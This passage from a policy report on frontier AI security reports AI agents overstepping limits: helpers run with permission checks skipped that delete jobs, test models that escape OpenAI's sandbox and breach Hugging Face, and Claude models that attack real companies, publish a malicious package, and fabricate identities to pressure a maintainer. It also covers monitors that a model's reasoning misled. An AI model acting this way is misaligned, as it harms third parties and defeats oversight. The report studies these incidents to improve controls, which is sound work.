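3. It creates an identity for the agent that records her name and the task. A gateway outside the agent's environment holds the real credentials and adds them to permitted requests, so the agent never has a credential to copy.
4. Any agent that the first one starts gets its own identity, with the same permissions or fewer.
5. The service counts the folders, jobs and outgoing data for all these agents together, so starting 200 of them does not create 200 quotas.

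The agents can now read only 300 of the 20,000 folders, or 1.5%, so they won't find instructions that an attacker has hidden in any of the others. An agent that follows instructions hidden in the 300 can still misuse what it finds there, but it can't reach other projects. Anthropic has a requirement similar to the third step for outside testers, who must keep the keys to its models outside the environment in which the model works.

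Writing the list of folders an agent may read is the hard part, because the agent often discovers what it needs only as it works. If it requests a folder that isn't on the list at two in the morning and the researcher sees the request at seven, the task is delayed by five hours. If the company makes the lists too short, the researcher will get so many requests that she stops reading them, as already seems to happen when people approve Claude Code's commands. It may be better to let agents read more widely within one compartment and require a person's approval only when they want to delete something, contact an outside address or access model weights.

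A ban on agents might not stop staff from using them. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of security, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that when a company refuses requests for agents, staff adopt them without permission and the company has no records of what those agents do. Clinton's employer sells agents, but the argument is plausible because an employee who has seen an agent finish a day's work in an hour will want to keep using it.

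In early 2026, few developers seem to have worked in the way described above. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. According to the law firm Akerman's *CEO Perspective*, METR saw none of the four impose strict, universal limits on what agents could do, or require human review of their work. The agents had permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. One company gave its agents separate logins with tailored limits, but outsiders can't easily tell which one, because METR let companies anonymise what they disclosed.

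METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about rogue deployments, which are groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small ones, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected shutting them down to become harder within months. An agent that runs under its own identity and loses its permissions after eight hours would have more trouble keeping such a group running than one that can use an employee's account indefinitely.

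Common standards for agent permissions are only beginning to appear. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, reports that NIST began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, with agent identity and authorisation as priorities. Each agent in those studies had a named human owner and its own virtual machine and email account. This arrangement makes an agent's actions easier to trace but does not narrow its permissions.

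Even narrow permissions can't prevent every accident, because an agent can influence people who have more access than it does. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* describes a case in which a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum, and the agent posted an answer without explicit approval. A second employee followed the advice, which set off a chain of events that ended in a data breach. Oso sells software for managing permissions, so it has a commercial interest in such stories. If its account is right, a rule against posting without approval would have helped, as would checking the advice before following it.

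### The unmonitored agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a case in which several of these weaknesses combined. An agent started a helper agent on a sensitive cluster, and the helper deleted a large number of jobs. Old instructions that nobody had revisited had made the first agent turn on a setting called "dangerously skip permissions" for its helpers. This setting lets Claude Code act without asking a person first.

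Automated monitoring covered neither the helpers nor the employee who set the task, so staff noticed and stopped the helpers only after the deletion. ai.rud.is does not give the date of the incident or how long the agents had been running. The report covers February to July 2026, so the incident probably happened or came to light in those months. Without a monitoring record, it is also hard to establish what else the agents did.

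Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. It was less confident about monitoring, which it admitted "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources, as quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An outside reviewer from METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring earlier in the year, according to ai.rud.is, and the company has fixed some of them.

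These changes make it harder to skip a check and easier to notice when one has been skipped, but a narrower permission would have dealt with the deletion more directly. If the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, as Anthropic believes, the scheduling software could have marked each job with the identity of the agent that started it and blocked any other agent from deleting it. The other jobs would then have survived the same mistake, even with no one watching.

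The case also falls outside the main danger that Anthropic's report tries to assess, since, as thezvi points out, its section on misaligned models covers intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes. That exclusion may be useful for studying a model's motives, but it is a poor guide to setting permissions, because an agent can lose a job without intending harm. thezvi also argues that any particular mistake this silly is unlikely, but that some mistake of the kind is certain to happen. If so, limiting the damage from the next forgotten setting matters more than fixing the old instructions.

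### Central records by January 2027

Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Meeting that goal would close the gap that this case exposed. Under the October 2026 version of the company's roadmap, AI will read the records and look for worrying behaviour by staff and models.

To explain an incident like the deletion, a record would need to link each command to the agent that gave it, the agent that started that agent, and the employee who set the original task. The cluster's software should write the record, so that an agent running with the wrong setting can't leave itself out. Investigators could then check whether the agent had confused two lists of jobs or had chosen to delete work it knew belonged to others.

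People could read only a tiny part of such records. The 200 agents in the example would produce 96,000 entries in an eight-hour day. If an AI monitor flagged one entry in a thousand, one researcher's agents would generate 96 alerts a day. Anthropic's existing monitoring sends about 50 cases a week from its internal traffic to human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is. One case can include many entries, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the software has to filter out nearly everything and still keep the few entries that matter.

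The records would also be a valuable target, because they could bring together code, experiment results and conversations with agents from projects that the company otherwise keeps apart. Anyone who could search them freely would get around information tenting. The company could let human analysts see only flagged cases and require a second person's approval to open anything else. The AI monitor still has to read all the records, including any instructions an attacker has hidden in them, so it should be able to raise an alert but not change files or send data anywhere else.

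## Copies made for testing

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic increased its monitoring of the agents its staff use for work, but it monitored the models it was testing much less closely. Anthropic admitted in August that the effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company monitored some high-risk tests live. For most others, software reviewed only a sample of the transcripts (logs of what a model wrote and did) after the test ended.

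An evaluation copy can be the most dangerous version of a model because its safeguards are reduced. In a test of hacking skill, testers switch off the classifiers, tell the model to break into something, and may let it work for far longer than a customer could. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public products.

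Testers also run these copies many times. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs, six of which led to a break-in at a real organisation. That is about one in 23,500, so a tester who watches a hundred runs will almost certainly see no break-ins. Someone who reads a random 1% of the transcripts has a 94% chance of missing all six.

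A capable model could harm other people's systems from inside such a test. The people responsible for security had reasons to see the tests as harmless, but those reasons did not account for this risk. The target is fictional, and at Anthropic the test machines have no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems, so an intruder would find little there worth stealing.

Arrangements made for convenience weakened the boundaries further. OpenAI gave its test agents a working computer, sometimes with a browser and a way to install software. Many research jobs shared one login to the internal service that supplied software packages. When an outside company builds the test environment, the developer may not know how the network is set up.

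### The models that left OpenAI's test environment

Only one of the incidents that came to light that summer, OpenAI's, involved models breaking out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The company was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with its normal safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

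In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet connection and could install software only through an internal package service. They got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service, then searched for the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's research systems, and on 19 July this set off the alert that led to their discovery. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

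OpenAI had already missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in the package service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new jobs. They let the cyber tests resume on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

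Each warning reached somebody, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the messages between agents were. A stricter access rule might not have helped. Somebody needed the authority to stop a test without first proving that it was dangerous.

OpenAI treated the prototype itself as a hazard. The company stopped ExploitGym, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked the weights. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On 29 July, at least six days after staff had reported the shutdown, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which was still running but had been getting little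 use.

Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype. But limits on how many people have access to a model, such as RAND's, are meant to prevent theft. They do not stop a model from reaching the internet after an authorised person has started it in the wrong place.

### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own logs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and all ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released products. Unlike helpful-only copies, they still had their safety training.

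Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the models did have internet access.

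- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
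- The internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the day it began the search. On 27 July it notified Irregular and started contacting the three organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these were the only cases. About a week later Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January during another exercise built by the same partner. The July search had missed a set of transcripts that included the one from this case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth case shows that an unfinished checkpoint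 can be capable enough to do harm, so restrictions on it are needed before the model is ready for release.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

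That finding makes the models look worse, but the open connection is no less important. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A developer can check a network setting before a test begins, but may have to run a new model to learn how it treats ambiguous evidence.

Two other developers, OpenAI and Meta, had incidents in the same tester's environments. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet during capture-the-flag tests after being told that they had no access. Meta's case became public a week later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), Meta had released the model in July, and the companies had run it in an environment designed to isolate it. An unnamed source told Mann, in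 *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Shepparton News reported that it was investigating.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all these disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, which the company had fixed before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic counted a different fictional scenario in each of its first three cases, so the two accounts are compatible only if Irregular means a setup that the exercises shared. Either way, three competing developers had relied on one contractor to isolate the tests, so its mistake exposed all of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as insisting that this was not a "sandbox escape" (a sandbox is an isolated computing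 environment). That is accurate, but the models still entered other companies' systems.

### Internet access by permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, had left its connection open on purpose. To compare two simulated networks, it ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. The models included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their developers' cyber classifiers switched off, a configuration ordinary customers cannot get.

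UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, mentioned earlier, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

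AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, and this boundary worked: none of the agents tried to break through it. But AISI had assumed that a model with internet access would use it to download tools and would leave strangers alone. Nobody had told the agents to limit themselves in this way, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

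AISI noticed after three days, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, and it also cut off internal access to the most capable models. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July activity. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its first three cases and about seven months to discover the one from January. AISI made the quickest discovery by monitoring network traffic, which does not require judging what a model believes or intends.

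### Rules for test environments

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, because a model can attack a real system during training as well as during testing. Both kinds of cyber test had resumed by 31 August, but some training environments still needed a manual review. OpenAI restarts work case by case, and it held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, as Casar noted.

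Before tests resumed, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows.

| Rule | What it requires | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | The environment connects only to the model's own interface | The model |
| Keys kept outside | The credentials for that interface stay where the agent cannot read them | The model |
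| Check before every evaluation | Testers confirm that the environment is sealed and the task solvable | People, who may not start without it |
| Written scope | Each prompt lists the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries | People, who must write it, and the model, if it obeys |
| Live monitoring | A monitor that knows the scope ends a run that leaves it and alerts a person | The model |
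| The pause | No cyber tests until the new measures were in place | People |

To check the sandbox, testers first examine its configuration, then tell the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model succeeds, it must stop and report it. Such a test might have exposed the open connection at Irregular in minutes. It would have been less certain to find the unknown flaw at OpenAI, although models that are good at finding such flaws are also the best available tool for looking for them.

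Confirming that a task is solvable removes one of the reasons for an agent to leave the test environment. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages to one another. AISI likewise found that some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe there was no permitted solution. It is cautious about attributing the agents' misbehavior to this belief, because some misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

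Under the rule about written scope, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the game. The first remains a valid instruction whatever the network allows. This wording takes no extra work, but it works only if the model obeys, so it cannot replace a closed connection.

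Live monitoring has to be fast. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. If they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. This rule removes the option of letting a suspicious run continue, as staff did on 27 June. But the two periods add up to an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was online. Anthropic's new classifier avoids the delay by blocking a flagged action before it happens, then ending the task and alerting a person. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

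OpenAI has also moved high-risk code into virtual machines, with separate network controls on each machine and on the cluster around it. It intends these layers to be independent, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the other. Before July, Anthropic relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

Most of these measures restrict what a copy can reach. Anthropic's list does not restrict who may start a copy or require anyone's approval to switch off its safeguards. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) told Meta that its disclosure called into question how the company authorises reduced guardrails during testing. The omission matters little for the accidents of 2026, since authorised people ran all the tests, but it matters more for deliberate misuse by staff, because an employee can still read a helpful-only copy's answers in a sealed environment. A company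 therefore needs a separate approval for reduced safeguards, ideally from someone outside the team that wants the result.

### Whether a sealed test can measure enough

AISI allowed internet access because human attackers look things up and download tools, and it wanted to know what a model could do in the same position. A model that fails in a sealed environment may have lacked only a public program that it could have downloaded in seconds. If its developer is reassured by that failure and releases the model with light safeguards, customers get a model that is better at hacking than the test suggested.

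Internet access can also spoil a measurement. OpenAI wanted to test whether its models could find and exploit flaws by themselves, but the models searched for the answers online. A score obtained this way is poor evidence of hacking skill. Testers can meet many ordinary needs by copying tools and documentation into the environment beforehand. OpenAI now lets high-risk jobs use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Such arrangements can still be risky, because OpenAI's models got out through a service that was meant to replace a direct connection.

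How a model treats real strangers is harder to reproduce. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It saw them only because the connection was open. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

Simulation later reproduced much of this behaviour. Anthropic built a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. A sealed test can therefore reveal this behaviour once its designers know what to look for. Anthropic is unsure how far the newer models' results apply outside the test, since those models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, but Mythos 5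 had written the same thing on the real internet.

Anthropic has not banned internet access outright. When a test of an unreleased model needs it, the company will work with the outside tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. This condition seems right because a tester who wants more realism must first show that somebody can end the run in time.

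The evidence on monitors is encouraging but thin. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but this is a lenient test because engineers built them with those incidents in mind. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case completely because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor that also checks network traffic is harder to mislead, because the traffic shows a connection to a public address whatever the model's reasoning.

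AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks, and its staff must justify internet access each time. When a test requires only public documentation, testers could let the agent read only approved sites and block it from posting, sending messages or opening accounts. These limits would have prevented most of what Mythos 5 did to the open-source project while leaving the model the tools AISI meant it to have.

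## Vendors, cloud operators and outside evaluators

Many outside organisations work closely with frontier models, including Irregular, the contractor whose misconfigured tests let several developers' models onto the internet. Data-labelling vendors employ people who write prompts and judge answers. Cloud operators own many of the machines the models run on, and outside evaluators look for dangers that a developer may have missed or played down. Their staff did not go through the developer's hiring process, so a developer that counts and vets only its own employees leaves them out.

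### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Developers rely on human judgement in post-training. A contractor may read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the developer then trains the model to write more answers like it. Other contractors do red-teaming, trying to get harmful answers out of a model so the developer can fix the weakness. Much of this work is most useful before a model's release, so contractors may work with models that customers cannot yet use.

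In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company about a problem at its data-labelling vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what Anthropic found, drawing on the company's August risk report. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which a program sends with each request to prove that it may use a model. They used the key to access models unrelated to their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

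The flaw stayed open for several weeks. The contractors could access Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, without the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

The 90-minute response was impressive, but it came after about two weeks in which Anthropic didn't know about the misuse. Responding in a day would have made the exposure only slightly longer, whereas noticing the misuse a week earlier would have halved it.

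It would have helped if the server had accepted each contractor's key only for the models in that contractor's assignment, because a stolen key could not then be used to reach any others. The company can also cap each key's usage and raise an alert when a key meant for rating answers is used for something else. Limits on access to weights would not have helped, because the contractors only sent queries.

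Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes unauthorised use of Mythos to a chain of breaches at third parties. This may be the same case, but the two accounts don't establish that.

Vendors can also leak know-how. An Anthropic contractor left a folder open to anyone, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The study found no evidence that anyone had misused it.

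### Eleven months without weapons filters

The missing classifiers were part of a much larger gap. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 but did not apply them until April 2026 to its human feedback platforms, where contractors and staff rate and test its models.

According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the would-be weapon makers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic now thinks such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example in red-teaming.

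The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

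| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming by contractors | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

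That conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker could hide most easily. A red-teamer is supposed to ask for dangerous information, so a real attempt would look like ordinary work. If four of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have had a 72% chance of missing all four. Reading the other 348 would have taken a small team perhaps a week.

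In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes it more likely that other similar gaps exist. It could look for them with little effort by using every platform once a day to send a request that the classifiers should block, and raising an alarm if an answer comes back. Over eleven months, this daily check would have given the company more than 300 chances to notice the gap.

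### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Contractors see only a model's answers. Cloud operators have the machines that run it, with the weights in usable form. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from their own data centres, and in November 2025, when Microsoft joined the other two, a critic argued on an internet forum that Anthropic was breaking its own security policy. The argument has five premises:

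1. The policy of May 2025 promises strong protection against theft by corporate espionage teams.
2. A team working for Amazon, Google or Microsoft would be a corporate espionage team, and none of the policy's exclusions covers it.
3. Many of these companies' ordinary data centres hold Claude's weights.
4. If a senior executive approved a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
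5. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights.

Nobody disputed the first premise. The critic inferred the third from the long list of cloud regions where customers can use Claude, and Anthropic's staff did not contest it. The company's deputy head of security replied that its ASL-3 protections cover every environment where it deploys models, including cloud data centres, and that it had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners.

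Most of the argument was about the second premise. The policy excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined by their access to systems that process weights. Another Anthropic employee at first replied that this exclusion put the critic's scenario out of scope, and thought a US government definition of insider threats supported counting people outside a company's own staff as insiders. The critic objected that everybody else they had asked took "insider" to mean somebody who works at Anthropic. By the critic's estimate, the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

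The employee then explained that they had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to systems instead. On that reading, Anthropic does promise to stop a technician who can reach a machine but has no permission to handle the weights.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Is a technician near the machines covered? | Are cloud staff authorised to handle weights covered? |
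|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | No | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Yes | No |
| Only Anthropic's own employees with such access | Yes | Yes |

"Covered" here means that Anthropic promises to protect against theft by that person. The employee's impression was that the company had strong protection against such technicians, but they added that this was not their decision and they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

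The fifth premise is about engineering. One participant described Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's own staff no way to read customers' data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. A technician who walks up to a server therefore can't simply plug in a drive and copy a model. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often succeeded, and that most data centres had not yet adopted the recommendations in Anthropic's own paper on protecting models from physical attacks.

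These replies concern different attackers. Nitro is good evidence against theft by a technician acting alone. It is weaker evidence against theft approved by executives at the company that designed it, because they could order changes to the hardware and to the building's entry records. The fourth premise assumes such approval.

The critic guessed that there was a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider trying to steal a rival's weights worthwhile within a year. They also sketched a case in which theft might be profitable, where 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model and stealing a rival's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely. The theft is then worth 3% of the company's value. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, it would be profitable on average unless discovery cost the company more than 30% of its value. A scandal might well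 cost less than that, but the executives who approved the theft would also risk prison, which a higher share price would not make up for.

The critic seems to be right about the wording, and Anthropic seems to be right that the danger was small. The critic did not think the company's choice was very reckless either, and mainly objected to a written promise that Anthropic and its readers understood differently. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026 but kept the exclusion, so it still matters whether "sophisticated insiders" includes people at its cloud providers. Anthropic could mostly settle that question by adding a sentence on roughly how many people at each provider have physical access and how many are authorised to handle weights.

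### From a chat window to a desk in the office

An evaluator's job, unlike a vendor's or cloud operator's, is to find out things a developer might prefer not to hear. How much evaluators can find out depends on their access, which has widened a great deal since 2025.

An evaluator with no access before release can only test the public product with its safeguards on, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Customers are already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the depth of access to a model, which can extend to its activations and weights, from the information an evaluator receives and the time available. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other assessments have lasted more than 20 working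 days. An evaluator who can read activations but has only three days may learn less than one who can only send queries but has a month to fix broken tests and follow up odd results.

The European code of practice asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that query access alone meets the code's lowest standard, partial access to a model's internals meets the middle one, and full access meets the highest.

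Some evaluators review a company's reasoning as well as its models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Most outsiders get less, but the reviewers still depended on Anthropic to choose the documents and answer accurately. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the researchers took no payment and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the models' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's investigation of what had gone wrong.

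On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also supplied equipment and a workspace. The team can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

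Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, would help competitors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore proposes that outsiders see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

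OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. With the work divided, none of them has to see everything, but a problem is more likely to fall outside all of their scopes.

### What METR could and could not publish

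Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first long stay at Anthropic. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

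METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to the findings, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

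This is better than a report with unmarked gaps because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust, though they still can't check them. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might have disagreed in those cases, so it could help to have a third party see the full version. If two evaluators had the same access and wrote separately, readers could see how much of the conclusion depends on one team's judgement.

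Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges was writing in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first promised this kind of access. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisor away, whereas METR has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. A financial auditor with ties like these would probably have to withdraw.

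Gyges's point about authority is hard to answer, because no rule requires Anthropic to keep working with METR. But ending the arrangement abruptly would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. Money is less of a problem than in ordinary auditing, where clients pay the auditor. METR relies on donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, though it does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot.

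### When the evaluator is the target

The earlier calculation, which used invented figures, put the yearly risk of a leak at about 4.9% if 50 people have access to the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised. Giving six outside evaluators the same access, which few evaluators need, raises the risk to 5.4%. If spies find evaluators easier targets and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the total becomes 7.7%. A company can reasonably accept the first increase in return for an independent check, but the second is large enough that it should care how well evaluators protect themselves.

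METR (2026) disclosed a security breach of its own. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of AI on METR's account.

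METR didn't notice the theft sooner because its own tests use AI models very heavily and often produce strange errors. The developer had given it the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. The attacker got a lot of free computing but nothing secret, because this researcher had no permission to use anything more sensitive than public models, and the key worked only for those.

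Compartmentalisation worked less well in May. METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to probe its public systems and sent its staff phishing messages. At the time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries. The database should have held only results from public models, but somebody had mistakenly added some data from private models. An independent researcher found and reported the hole, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

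METR sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive. The first is published material, and the second is unpublished work on public models. The third covers private models, hidden reasoning and models without safeguards, and the fourth covers training methods, release dates and incidents inside companies. In March this system protected the private models because the researcher's permissions matched the categories. In May it failed because some data from the third category was in a database meant for the second. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a head of security, made its credentials expire sooner and begun monitoring for unusual key use.

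### Knowledge that travels between companies

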